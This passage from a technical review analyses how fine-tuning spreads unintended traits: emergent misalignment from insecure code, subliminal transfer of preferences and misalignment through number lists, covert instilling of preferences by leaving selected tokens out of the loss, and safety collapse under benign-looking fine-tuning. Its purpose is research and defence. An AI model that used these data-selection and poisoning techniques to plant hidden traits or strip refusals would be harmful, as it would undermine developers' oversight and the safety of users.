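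Kowal and colleagues used attribution scores to select the most influential part of their insecure-code mixture. Models trained on that part alone had "evil" scores about ten times as high as those of models trained on the whole mixture. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored individual tokens (words or word pieces) instead of whole examples, based on how much an earlier fine-tuning run had raised each token's likelihood. They then trained new models that ignored the highest-scoring tokens. This cut emergent misalignment by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens had no effect. In the Llama model, the highest-scoring tokens seemed to convey the advice's confidence more than its subject. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these traits explained only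 part of the ranking.

These scores can forecast the outcome of a second training run, but only after a first run has produced a misaligned model. Paulo and colleagues found that the scores work less well when the first run uses a different, smaller model. For bad advice about cars, the rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for repeated runs of the same model. For career and educational advice, some of the correlations between models were negative.

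## Why can a model's traits spread through data that never mentions them?

A model can pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their experiments used distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). They proved a theorem that explains part of the effect with a first-order calculation at the starting weights.

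### Passing on a preference through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) which tells it that it loves a certain animal. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
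3. The student trains on the remaining lists by SFT, without the teacher's system prompt.
4. The experimenters ask the student about its favourite animal.

Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that when Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and cats. The student chose cats in 91.1% of 2,000 answers, up from 3.1% before training. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference chose cats in 2.9% of answers, so training on numbers does not itself create the preference.

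Misalignment can spread in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes teacher models that became misaligned through narrow fine-tuning and then answered prompts from an unrelated, harmless dataset. A language model removed any answers that were incoherent or still seemed misaligned, but training on the rest made the student models somewhat misaligned too. The effect was weaker when students were trained only on the teacher's words than when they were trained on its probabilities for every possible next token.

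Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a code for "owl" that would work on any model, because the student's starting weights should then have mattered less.

### The theorem

Suppose the teacher and student have the same architecture and the same starting weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, which could reward a preference for owls:

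$$\Delta\theta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta_0)$$

The student then takes one small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs $f$ on some inputs $x$. These can be any inputs, including ones unrelated to the teacher's training. With squared error, the student's imitation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_S(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0+\Delta\theta_T)\big\|^2$$

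According to the theorem, the student's step lowers $\mathcal{L}_T$ to first order, unless the teacher's step had no first-order effect on the outputs that the student imitates. In that case, $\mathcal{L}_T$ is unchanged to first order.

The proof starts with the difference between the teacher's outputs and the student's. Because they share their starting weights, this difference comes entirely from the teacher's step. It is approximately $J(x)\,\Delta\theta_T$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of output gradients at $\theta_0$. The student's step, with learning rate $\alpha$, is therefore

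$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,\Delta\theta_T$$

The matrix in the middle contains the same gradients as the eNTK, multiplied in the opposite order. It is positive semidefinite, meaning that multiplying it by any vector on both sides never gives a negative number. The inner product of the two updates is

$$\langle\Delta\theta_T,\,\Delta\theta_S\rangle \approx \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|J(x)\,\Delta\theta_T\big\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

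The teacher's step follows the negative gradient of its own loss. The student's step has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's step, so to first order, it cannot increase that loss.

Language models normally learn to match probabilities rather than minimise squared error. The squared length in the last formula then becomes the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities, and this variance cannot be negative either. Training on words sampled from the teacher gives the same update on average as training on the teacher's probabilities in the same contexts, although filtering the samples can change that average.

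### An example with two weights

A toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Its output on a question about owls is $q = a + 2b$, and its output on a number prompt is $n = a - b$. Training the teacher on the loss $\tfrac12(q-1)^2$ raises $q$ toward 1.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the teacher's step takes the weights to (0.1, 0.2). This raises $q$ to 0.5 and, as a side effect, lowers $n$ to −0.1. The student is trained only on the teacher's $n$. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step takes the student's weights to (−0.05, 0.05), which matches the teacher's $n$ exactly. That step also raises the student's $q$ from 0 to 0.05 and lowers the teacher's loss, computed at the student's weights, from 0.5 to 0.451.

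In this model, the gradients of $q$ and $n$ have a negative inner product, so a gradient step that raises one lowers the other. The student's $q$ still moves in the same direction as the teacher's because this reversal happens twice. Raising the teacher's $q$ lowered its $n$, and lowering the student's $n$ then raised its $q$.

The argument fails if the student has a different starting point. If the student starts at (0, 0.2), its $n$ is −0.2 and must rise to match the teacher's. The step that raises $n$ also lowers the student's $q$ from 0.40 to 0.35, away from the teacher's target.

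### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not give the size of the effect. In the example, the student copied $n$ perfectly, but its gain in $q$ was only a tenth of the teacher's.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, turn this fraction into a forecast. They approximate the smallest change in the weights that would reproduce the teacher's outputs, then divide its effect on the trait by that of the teacher's own change. To test the forecast, they trained models to recognise both digits and clothing, and copied them to make teachers and students. They then trained the teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, and the students to imitate only the teachers' outputs for digits.

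| Model | Forecast fraction | Student's confusion rate divided by teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Two small convolutional networks | About 0 | About 0 |
| Narrow ordinary network | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum circuit | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The forecasts were in the right order, but the one for the ordinary network was much too low. The calculation uses the trained teacher's weights, so it can forecast what the student will learn only after the teacher has been trained, though before the student has.

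The theorem also covers only the loss that the teacher trained on, not the teacher's side effects. If the two-weight model had a third output equal to $a$, the teacher's step would raise it by 0.1, but the student's step would lower it by 0.05. Similarly, if a teacher becomes broadly misaligned by training on insecure code, the theorem predicts that a student will move towards writing insecure code, but it does not guarantee that the student will become misaligned on other subjects. It also does not guarantee that the student will acquire exactly the teacher's preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to express traits similar to the teacher's.

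The proof assumes that the student uses plain gradient descent. Adam can reverse the sign of a one-step forecast, as described earlier, so training the student with Adam could raise the teacher's loss.

In the best-known animal experiments, the teacher gets its preference from a system prompt, not from a gradient step. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews evidence that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector added to the model's activations. Adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a bias weight, so a prompted teacher may behave roughly like a model whose weights have changed slightly. These experiments would then come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, but still would not meet them exactly.

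### Does the alignment last?

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the explanation over about 300 training steps. The networks had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on digits using the first ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher had and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

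The student never trained on a digit, but it recognised 55.3% of test digits on average across 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. The imitation gradient and the digit gradient had a positive inner product at 78% of steps. Their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075, so a very weak alignment accumulated into a large effect.

Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each imitation gradient that was aligned with the digit gradient. The student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.1%. This is strong causal evidence for the first-order explanation in a small network. But they recalculated the gradients throughout training, so the result does not show that gradients from the starting weights would have been enough.

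In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues got 75.2% accuracy when the networks shared their starting weights and 9.5% when they did not. They also try to extend the proof to many steps by splitting each update into a part that always helps and parts caused by changing gradients and by the teacher's other training examples. They treat those other parts as noise that averages out, but do not prove this.

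Moving the teacher further does not always strengthen the transfer. When Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell. Moving further gives the student a clearer signal but makes the straight-line approximation less accurate.

### Which tokens and layers carry the trait?

Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would predict different numbers. Ignoring these tokens in training removed most of the effect. This fits the first-order account, since the student can learn about the trait only where it changes the teacher's predictions.

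The numbers' overall frequencies can also carry a preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared at the start of the teacher's lists. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models with about a billion weights. Earlier experiments on chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

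Much of the trait seems to lie along one direction inside the model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes evidence that the student learns a vector aligned with the teacher's steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing the student's vector while the student generated answers eliminated nearly all of the effect. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the student's activations matched the teacher's steering vector most closely near the layers where the experimenters had applied that vector.

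Nief and colleagues found the effect mainly in early feed-forward layers, at tokens that appeared in both training and testing. For Qwen with its default system prompt, switching on the trained adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. When they trained the model with a ChatGPT system prompt, it mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in about 1% under Qwen's default prompt. Shared tokens should give the training and test prompts more similar gradients, so the one-step formula would predict some dependence on context.

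### Are LoRA and shared weights necessary?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. The effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect in Pythia-160M by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. So the effect doesn't require LoRA in every model, although it clearly depends on how the model is trained.

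Tang and colleagues also dispute that shared weights are necessary. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many ended up giving the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same random initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
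| Pythia: different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same random initial weights, different pretraining data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different initial weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Only the pairs with the same pretrained model satisfy the theorem's assumption. The other pairs have different weights when distillation begins, even if their weights matched before pretraining. The results contradict Li and colleagues' claim that a shared start is a strict prerequisite, but not the theorem, which covers only the case where the weights match. The much larger increases within the same model are also consistent with the theorem. It doesn't explain the smaller transfers between different models, which may occur because models trained on similar text learn some of the same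 associations between numbers and words.

Training can produce a preference without a teacher when first-order scores are used to choose which numbers count towards the loss. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, first trained a model on lists of uniformly random numbers. They then estimated how much training on each number would push that model towards naming a chosen animal. Finally, they trained a new copy of the original model on the same lists, but left selected numbers out of the loss. This changed which animal the new model named as its favourite. The results are preliminary, and the scores came from a model that had already trained on the numbers. The most effective numbers also varied between models, even those pretrained by the same recipe with different random seeds and data orders.

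## Why do forecasts fail when the model's features change?

A forecast from the starting weights can be wrong even when every gradient in it is exact. Some errors come from extrapolating the first step too far, and a forecaster can correct these without measuring the model again. Feature change is harder to correct because it alters the eNTK, which the whole forecast depends on.

### Errors that a fixed eNTK can correct

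One such error occurs because the softmax is nonlinear, as in the earlier three-answer example. A forecaster can avoid it by extrapolating the logits and then applying the softmax.

The residuals also change as the model learns. Suppose a model has one numerical output and a squared-error loss, and its output on the training input starts 2 below the target. The eNTK is 1 between the training input and itself, and 0.6 between the training input and a test input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the training output by 0.2 and the test output by 0.12. Multiplying the first step's effect by 100 gives a forecast rise of 12 on the test input after 100 steps. But each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the training output levels off at its target and the test output rises by only 1.2. When training penalises an answer, the residual can grow, and the same extrapolation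 would underestimate the effect.

To correct both errors, the forecaster can follow a linearised model through the whole of training:

$$z_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = z(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta z(x;\theta_0)\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

At each step, the forecaster applies the softmax to the current linearised logits, works out the new residuals and multiplies them by the same eNTK. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning this way, as regression with a constant kernel.

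The calculation needs the eNTK between every pair of training examples, because learning one example changes the residuals of the others. With 10,000 examples, there are about 50 million pairs. Training the linearised model directly avoids calculating the eNTK for each pair, but takes at least as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

Neither correction helps if the gradients are out of date. *GradShield* (2026) scores a training example by its first-order effect on safety, averaged over the training run. The formula requires gradients from the model at each stage of training, but the method takes them from the initial model to save computation.

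### Small effects that add up

Side effects can build up from many examples that each contribute very little. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) followed the weights of Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. The weights moved steadily along directions associated with unsafe answers, but hardly at all along a direction associated with safe ones.

A short training run can therefore be a poor guide to a long one. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples from Alpaca. The model gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000.

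A fixed eNTK can include such effects if the forecaster adds them up before discarding the small ones. Suppose 10,000 examples have unrelated gradients of equal length, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.001 with the test gradient. The compression described earlier, with its typical error of 0.01, would hide the effect of any single example. But the true similarities add up to 10, while the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 1.

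If the eNTK slightly underestimates every similarity by the end of training, the errors add up instead of canceling, and the total error grows as fast as the effect itself.

### An effect that the starting eNTK misses completely

A model with three weights shows how feature change can create a side effect where the forecast is zero. Its output is

$$f(x) = v\,(w\cdot x)$$

where $w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is the model's only feature and $v$ is its last layer. Let $v = 1$ and $w = (0, 1)$ at the start. We train the model on the input $(1, 0)$ with squared error, towards a target $t$, and observe its output on $(0, 1)$, which starts at 1.

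With the weights in the order $v, w_1, w_2$, the gradient of the output is $(0, 1, 0)$ on the training input and $(1, 0, 1)$ on the observed input. Their inner product is 0, so the forecast is no change in the observed output. Training the linearised model to the end gives the same forecast.

With $t = 2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $w_1$ from 0 to 0.2 and leaves $v$ at 1, so the observed output stays at 1, as forecast. But the training input now has a feature of 0.2 instead of 0, so the second step also raises $v$, to 1.036. The observed output equals $v\,w_2$, so it rises too.

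The representation part of the eNTK between the two inputs is $w_1w_2$, which starts at 0 and grows with $w_1$. The gradient part stays at 0.

With very small steps (gradient flow), we can calculate the end point exactly, because $v^2 - w_1^2$ stays at its starting value of 1. Training ends when $v\,w_1 = t$, which gives

$$v^2 = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4t^2}}{2}$$

For small targets, the observed output therefore rises by about $t^2/2$. The table compares this approximation with the exact result.

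| Target $t$ | Forecast from the starting eNTK | Forecast with $t^2/2$ added | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.60 |

A second-order forecast can thus detect the start of feature change from the starting weights alone. But at $t = 2$ its error is more than twice that of the first-order forecast, so adding the next term does not always improve the forecast.

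The missed effect also keeps the same sign when the training target is reversed. Training towards −2 makes $w_1$ negative but still raises $v$, so the observed output ends at 1.60 again. Under a first-order forecast, reversing the target would reverse the side effect.

### What makes the eNTK change?

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues separate two errors in a forecast linearised at the starting weights. First, the outputs curve as the weights move. Second, the training gradients change, so later updates move the weights in directions that the starting gradients did not include. In the three-weight model, all of the error is of the second kind. If we knew the final weights, the linear formula would give the observed output exactly, because $v$ is the only weight affecting that output that has changed. The forecast fails because the starting gradients do not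 show that $v$ will move.

For a squared-error loss, Awasthi and colleagues prove that the average squared forecast error caused by the outputs' curvature is at most proportional to the fourth power of the distance the weights move. Halving the distance cuts this bound by a factor of 16. Small movements make a first-order forecast more accurate, but they don't prevent side effects. Awasthi and colleagues also prove a minimum size for the side effect when the training gradients overlap enough with those of the other inputs. In the three-weight model the overlap is zero, so the proven minimum is zero, but the output still changes.

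Feature change matters more when residuals are large. Malladi and colleagues analyse a three-layer linear network and find that the error in a first-order forecast of one step's effect is proportional to the square of the residual. The error is therefore large in pretraining and small in fine-tuning, where the model already does fairly well on the task. The $t^2/2$ in our example follows the same pattern, because the residual starts at $-t$.

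A larger last layer has the opposite effect, as Tomihari and Sato found for classifiers. If $v$ starts at 3 and $w_2$ at one third, the observed output still starts at 1, but training to the same target of 2 raises it only to 1.02.

One way to measure the problem is to compare the kernel before and after training. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) divides the size of the change by the size of the original kernel. In our example, this ratio is about 0.06 for a target of 0.1 and 1.75 for a target of 2. In the 2019 experiments, a fixed kernel taken from the end of training generalised essentially as well as the trained network, but a forecaster can't use this kernel because it doesn't exist until the model has been trained.

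*Lazy vs hasty* (2022) reviews work which found that the kernel tends to specialise to the training task outside the lazy regime. Its own experiments suggest that feature learning gives more weight to easy examples early in training. If so, a linearised model may also mispredict the order in which examples are learned, and therefore the residuals it was supposed to correct.

### Can curvature undo a safe start?

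*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) applies a similar argument to safety. Some defences assume that fine-tuning will not damage refusals if its updates are orthogonal (at right angles) to the weight directions that refusals depend on. The paper argues that updates can start out orthogonal and still bend towards those directions during training.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and let $s$ be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Under gradient flow, the weights follow the path

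$$\theta(s) - \theta_0 = -s\,g(\theta_0) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\nabla g(\theta_0)\,g(\theta_0) + O(s^3)$$

The $s$ term is a straight line. The $s^2$ term is the bend, which arises because the gradient changes as the weights move.

In the three-weight model, $g$ is $(0, -t, 0)$ at the start, which is orthogonal to the gradient of the observed output, $(1, 0, 1)$. But $\nabla g\,g$ is $(t^2, -t, 0)$, and its inner product with $(1, 0, 1)$ is $t^2$, so the observed output initially rises as $t^2s^2/2$.

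To define the sensitive directions, the paper uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how much the model's probabilities change when the weights move slightly. The sensitive directions are the $d$ eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and $P$ is the projection onto them. The paper's Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. The $d$ largest eigenvalues are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
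2. Training starts almost orthogonal to these directions, so $\|P g(\theta_0)\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. The bend points towards them, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g(\theta_0)\,g(\theta_0)\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

If all three hold, the movement along the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, satisfies

$$\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(s)-\theta_0)\| \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}s^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon s - O(s^3)$$

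Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The paper takes the loss of safety to be about half the square of this movement, and concludes that the loss grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^2s^4$. Doubling the training time would then make the loss 16 times as large. This could look like a sudden collapse even though the change is smooth.

### Gaps in the argument

The fourth-power result assumes that the starting model exactly matches an ideal safe model on the relevant prompts. Its safety is then at a maximum, so small changes to the weights have no first-order effect on it. An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption, which is the lower bound on damage that the proof needs. If the starting model is only partly safe, fine-tuning could raise or lower its safety in direct proportion to training time.

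The proof also has a gap. It subtracts a remainder of order $s^3$ from a term of order $s^4$, but $s^3$ is larger than $s^4$ when $s$ is small. At $s = 0.01$ it is 100 times as large, so the lower bound can be negative and guarantee nothing.

Tracking the logits directly might repair the proof. If the logits don't change to first order, they move in proportion to $s^2$, and the divergence between the old and new probabilities grows as $s^4$. But the curvature of the logits adds another $s^2$ term. The Alignment Instability Condition leaves out this term, which could cancel the one from the bend.

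The results also hold only for gradient flow over some short initial period, and the paper doesn't establish whether a typical fine-tuning run stays within that period. A June 2026 abstract by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, presents the same framework more cautiously. It says curvature "can induce" drift towards the sensitive directions, whereas the earlier paper described the damage as inevitable.

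### What do the experiments support?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tests the first part of its condition by calculating $F$ from gradients on 100 safe answers. The eigenvalues fall sharply, as the condition requires, but a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some concentration was certain.

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence because they compare safety with the ability to answer science questions, using 100 inputs for each. The largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for science questions.

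The other main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. For each trained model, an overlap score measured how far the weights had moved along the sensitive directions. The score mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones with full fine-tuning, but had no clear relationship with harm with LoRA.

The overlap score failed on the most interesting dataset, the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected by their gradients. Full fine-tuning on these examples raised LLaMA's harmfulness score to 3.70 out of 5, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, but their overlap scores did not clearly stand out from those of benign data. The paper also describes two other datasets as seemingly benign, but they contain risky financial advice and bad medical advice, which a reader could recognise as dangerous.

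The paper presents the overlap score as a way to assess risk in advance, but calculating it requires the trained weights. The score also can't show whether the weights curved into the sensitive directions or moved along them from the first step. The experiments didn't measure $\gamma$ or the fourth-power growth. The paper says that calculating the necessary curvature takes too much compute, but $\nabla g\,g$ is the product of a matrix with a single vector. One can estimate it by measuring how the gradient changes after a tiny step along it, which takes only two gradient calculations.

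Guo and colleagues' results support part of the argument. They used gradients to pick 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety, then fine-tuned all the weights of a safety-trained Llama model on them. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 54%, compared with 83% for random examples, so choosing examples that looked safe at the starting weights did not keep the model safe. But the examples were chosen for low similarity to harmful answers, and such examples could still directly reduce refusals to first order.

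They also found that safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, making the model less sensitive in the relevant directions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment occupies unusually sharp directions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue for safety rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer but fell further in the middle layers. For science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer.

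Part of this change may come from the residuals. Guo and colleagues calculated $F$ from the gradients of refusals, and these gradients grow when refusals become less likely. If the probability of a refusal token fell from 0.90 to 0.67, the squared residual would rise about elevenfold with no change in the eNTK. But this would tend to raise the eigenvalues in every layer, so it doesn't easily explain why the eigenvalues in the middle layers fell.

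Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the model unchanged. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only 10 safety examples after the 100-example runs, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased the features that produce refusals.

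### Is it enough to find the safety directions once?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calls projecting updates away from safety directions a "snapshot solution" unless the method keeps updating those directions. In the three-weight model, the outcome depends on how the method uses the snapshot. The table gives the observed output after training to a target of 2. Perfect protection would leave that output at 1.

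| Protection | Final output |
|---|---|
| None, or on the first step only | 1.60 |
| Remove the starting direction from every update | 0.83 |
| Recalculate the direction before every update | 1.00 |

Removing the starting direction $(1, 0, 1)$ from only the first update has no effect, because that update is already orthogonal to it. Removing it from every update forces $w_2$ to fall by as much as $v$ rises. Their product still changes, but by much less. At a target of 0.1, the error falls from 0.005 to about 0.000006.

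The paper's theorem assumes training without projection, so it does not cover this second method. If a method removes the original safety directions from every update, the weights cannot move along them, regardless of the loss's curvature. The method can still fail if safety comes to depend on different directions, or if larger movements have effects beyond first order. It must also project the final update instead of the gradient, because Adam's rescaling can reintroduce movement along the directions that the projection removed.

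*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses activations on harmful prompts, rather than gradients, to project updates. The method allows only weight changes that have almost no effect on a layer's output for those prompts. If every trained layer were protected this way and the effect were exactly zero, the model's outputs on those prompts would stay fixed, because no layer would pass a change to the next. In the three-weight model, this would freeze $v$ and $w_2$ and leave the observed output at exactly 1. In a real model, small leftover effects can accumulate, and the model will also receive harmful prompts that were not used to build the projection.

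Projecting at every step does not remove all risk either. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proves a bound on how far the safety loss can drift under such a method, but notes that second-order effects and noise can still cause some drift. Deliberate attacks are harder to resist. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that when training used harmful examples, limits on weight distance, on gradient direction and on internal representations each failed to preserve safety.

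Recalculating the directions periodically during training is a compromise between using one snapshot and recalculating them constantly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this every $K$ steps to protect general abilities during safety training, which takes a few extra gradient calculations each time. To choose $K$, a developer could measure how quickly the directions turn, as *RefusalGuard* (2026) does by re-estimating refusal directions at checkpoints and comparing them with the originals. The interval may need to be short, because the elevenfold change that Guo and colleagues measured took only 25 updates.

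## How accurate have first-order forecasts proved in tests?

Researchers have tested first-order calculations in two main ways. Some compare the results of real fine-tuning with a prediction calculated from gradients at the starting weights. Others test data attribution by retraining a model without some of its training examples and comparing the result with the prediction. Most of these tests don't measure side effects, but they show how far ahead gradients can predict.

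### Kernel regression against real fine-tuning

If the eNTK stays constant, every training step adds a multiple of the same similarities to the model's output. For a model with one output, the fine-tuned model must then have the form

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathcal{K}(x,x_i)$$

where $f_0$ is the starting model and $\alpha_i$ is the total push from training example $i$. Kernel regression skips the training run and chooses the $\alpha_i$ directly, so that the formula fits the training labels.

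Malladi and colleagues compared this method, kernel regression, with real fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Fine-tuning took about 1,000 to 12,000 steps, depending on the task. Kernel regression consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score, their threshold for success, on 12 of the 14 tasks.

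Two models can both be right 85% of the time and still make different mistakes, so Malladi and colleagues ran a second test. They put the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model from the previous section and measured its accuracy.

This tests only whether the outputs change linearly with the weights. It is not a forecast, because it uses the final weights $\theta_T$. The table gives accuracy with 64 examples per class and training with Adam.

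| Task | Before training | Linearised model | Kernel regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| CR (sentiment of product reviews) | 86.2% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 65.4% | 74.2% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| SNLI (the same, for image captions) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 64.1% | 76.9% |

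On the two sentiment tasks, all three methods reached nearly the same accuracy. On SNLI, the linearised model improved only about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did. With 16 examples per class, it was less accurate on MNLI and SNLI than the model had been before training.

Kernel regression did better than the linearised model on the three harder tasks. The starting gradients therefore allowed a better solution than linear extrapolation to the fine-tuned weights gives, and that extrapolation does not describe how real training reached its solution. The linearised result is more informative for forecasting than the accuracy of kernel regression.

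Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed both tests and a third, which checked whether the eNTK had changed too much. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, so the count is only a rough summary.

### Why the prompt mattered

For most of these experiments, Malladi and colleagues turned each task into a missing-word problem. For example, they added "It was" and a blank after a review, then compared the model's logits for "great" and "terrible". The usual alternative is to attach a new output layer and train it on the labels.

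The prompt made kernel regression much more accurate. On SST-2, with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, kernel regression came within 0.5 percentage points of fine-tuning with the prompt, but fell 7.9 points short with a new output layer.

Their explanation is that a good prompt frames the task as something the model already learned to do in pretraining, so the residuals start small and the features need to change little. They prove a version of this for very wide networks. If a model's residuals on a task shrink to zero as the network gets wider, fine-tuning on that task approaches the kernel regime.

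The failures fit this explanation. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the prompt was only a colon, and kernel regression reached 77.8%, compared with 93.2% for fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. The prompts for MNLI and SNLI put the word "Maybe" between two sentences, which was often ungrammatical. However, Malladi and colleagues pointed out these flaws after seeing the results. Their experiment with the sentiment prompts is better evidence. When they removed the words "It was", leaving only the blank, kernel regression did poorly on those tasks too.

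If they are right, forecasts from the starting weights should work best when the model can already nearly do what it is being fine-tuned to do. The forecasts should work less well for unfamiliar facts, where the residuals are large and, as the experiments on hallucination showed, side effects can be serious.

The effect of more training data varied by task. With 512 examples per class instead of 16, the gap between fine-tuning and kernel regression grew from 0.5 to 8.5 points on a paraphrase task but shrank from 24 to 9 points on TREC.

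In theory, the sign-based kernel described earlier is the right one for Adam early in training. On most tasks it did about as well as a symmetric version, which takes the signs of both gradients. But on TREC, with 64 examples per class, it scored 21%, compared with 82% for the symmetric version. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the low score came from the non-standard method needed to fit an asymmetric kernel.

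All these experiments measure accuracy on the task the model trained on. They support using a constant eNTK for some kinds of fine-tuning, but they do not test whether it predicts changes outside that task.

### Does the eNTK stay stable?

Ren's experiment with handwritten digits supported a weaker claim, that the ranking of influences stays fairly stable even while the kernel's size changes. In their third test, Malladi and colleagues compared each entry of a language model's eNTK before and after fine-tuning, and counted the features as fixed if the average relative change was below 2. This threshold is lenient, since a model would pass even if every entry doubled. SNLI and MNLI passed despite failing the other tests, so this measure does not distinguish the tasks where forecasts work from those where they fail.

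In the results described in earlier sections, the similarities behind over-refusal stayed fairly stable during safety training, but those between insecure code and misaligned answers changed greatly when one model was trained on that code. Stability therefore seems to depend on which similarities are measured and what the training teaches.

### Gradients before and after a warm-up run

LESS, the data-selection method of Xia and colleagues, normally takes its gradients from a short warm-up run. To test whether this run was necessary, they also chose data using gradients from the original Llama-2-7B. In each case they trained the model for four epochs on the highest-scoring 5% of about 270,000 examples. The table gives the average score on three benchmarks.

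| Gradients used to choose the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 46.0 |
| Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning | 46.2 |
| After warm-up on 5% of the data | 49.3 |
| After warm-up on 25% of the data | 49.9 |
| After warm-up on all the data | 50.5 |

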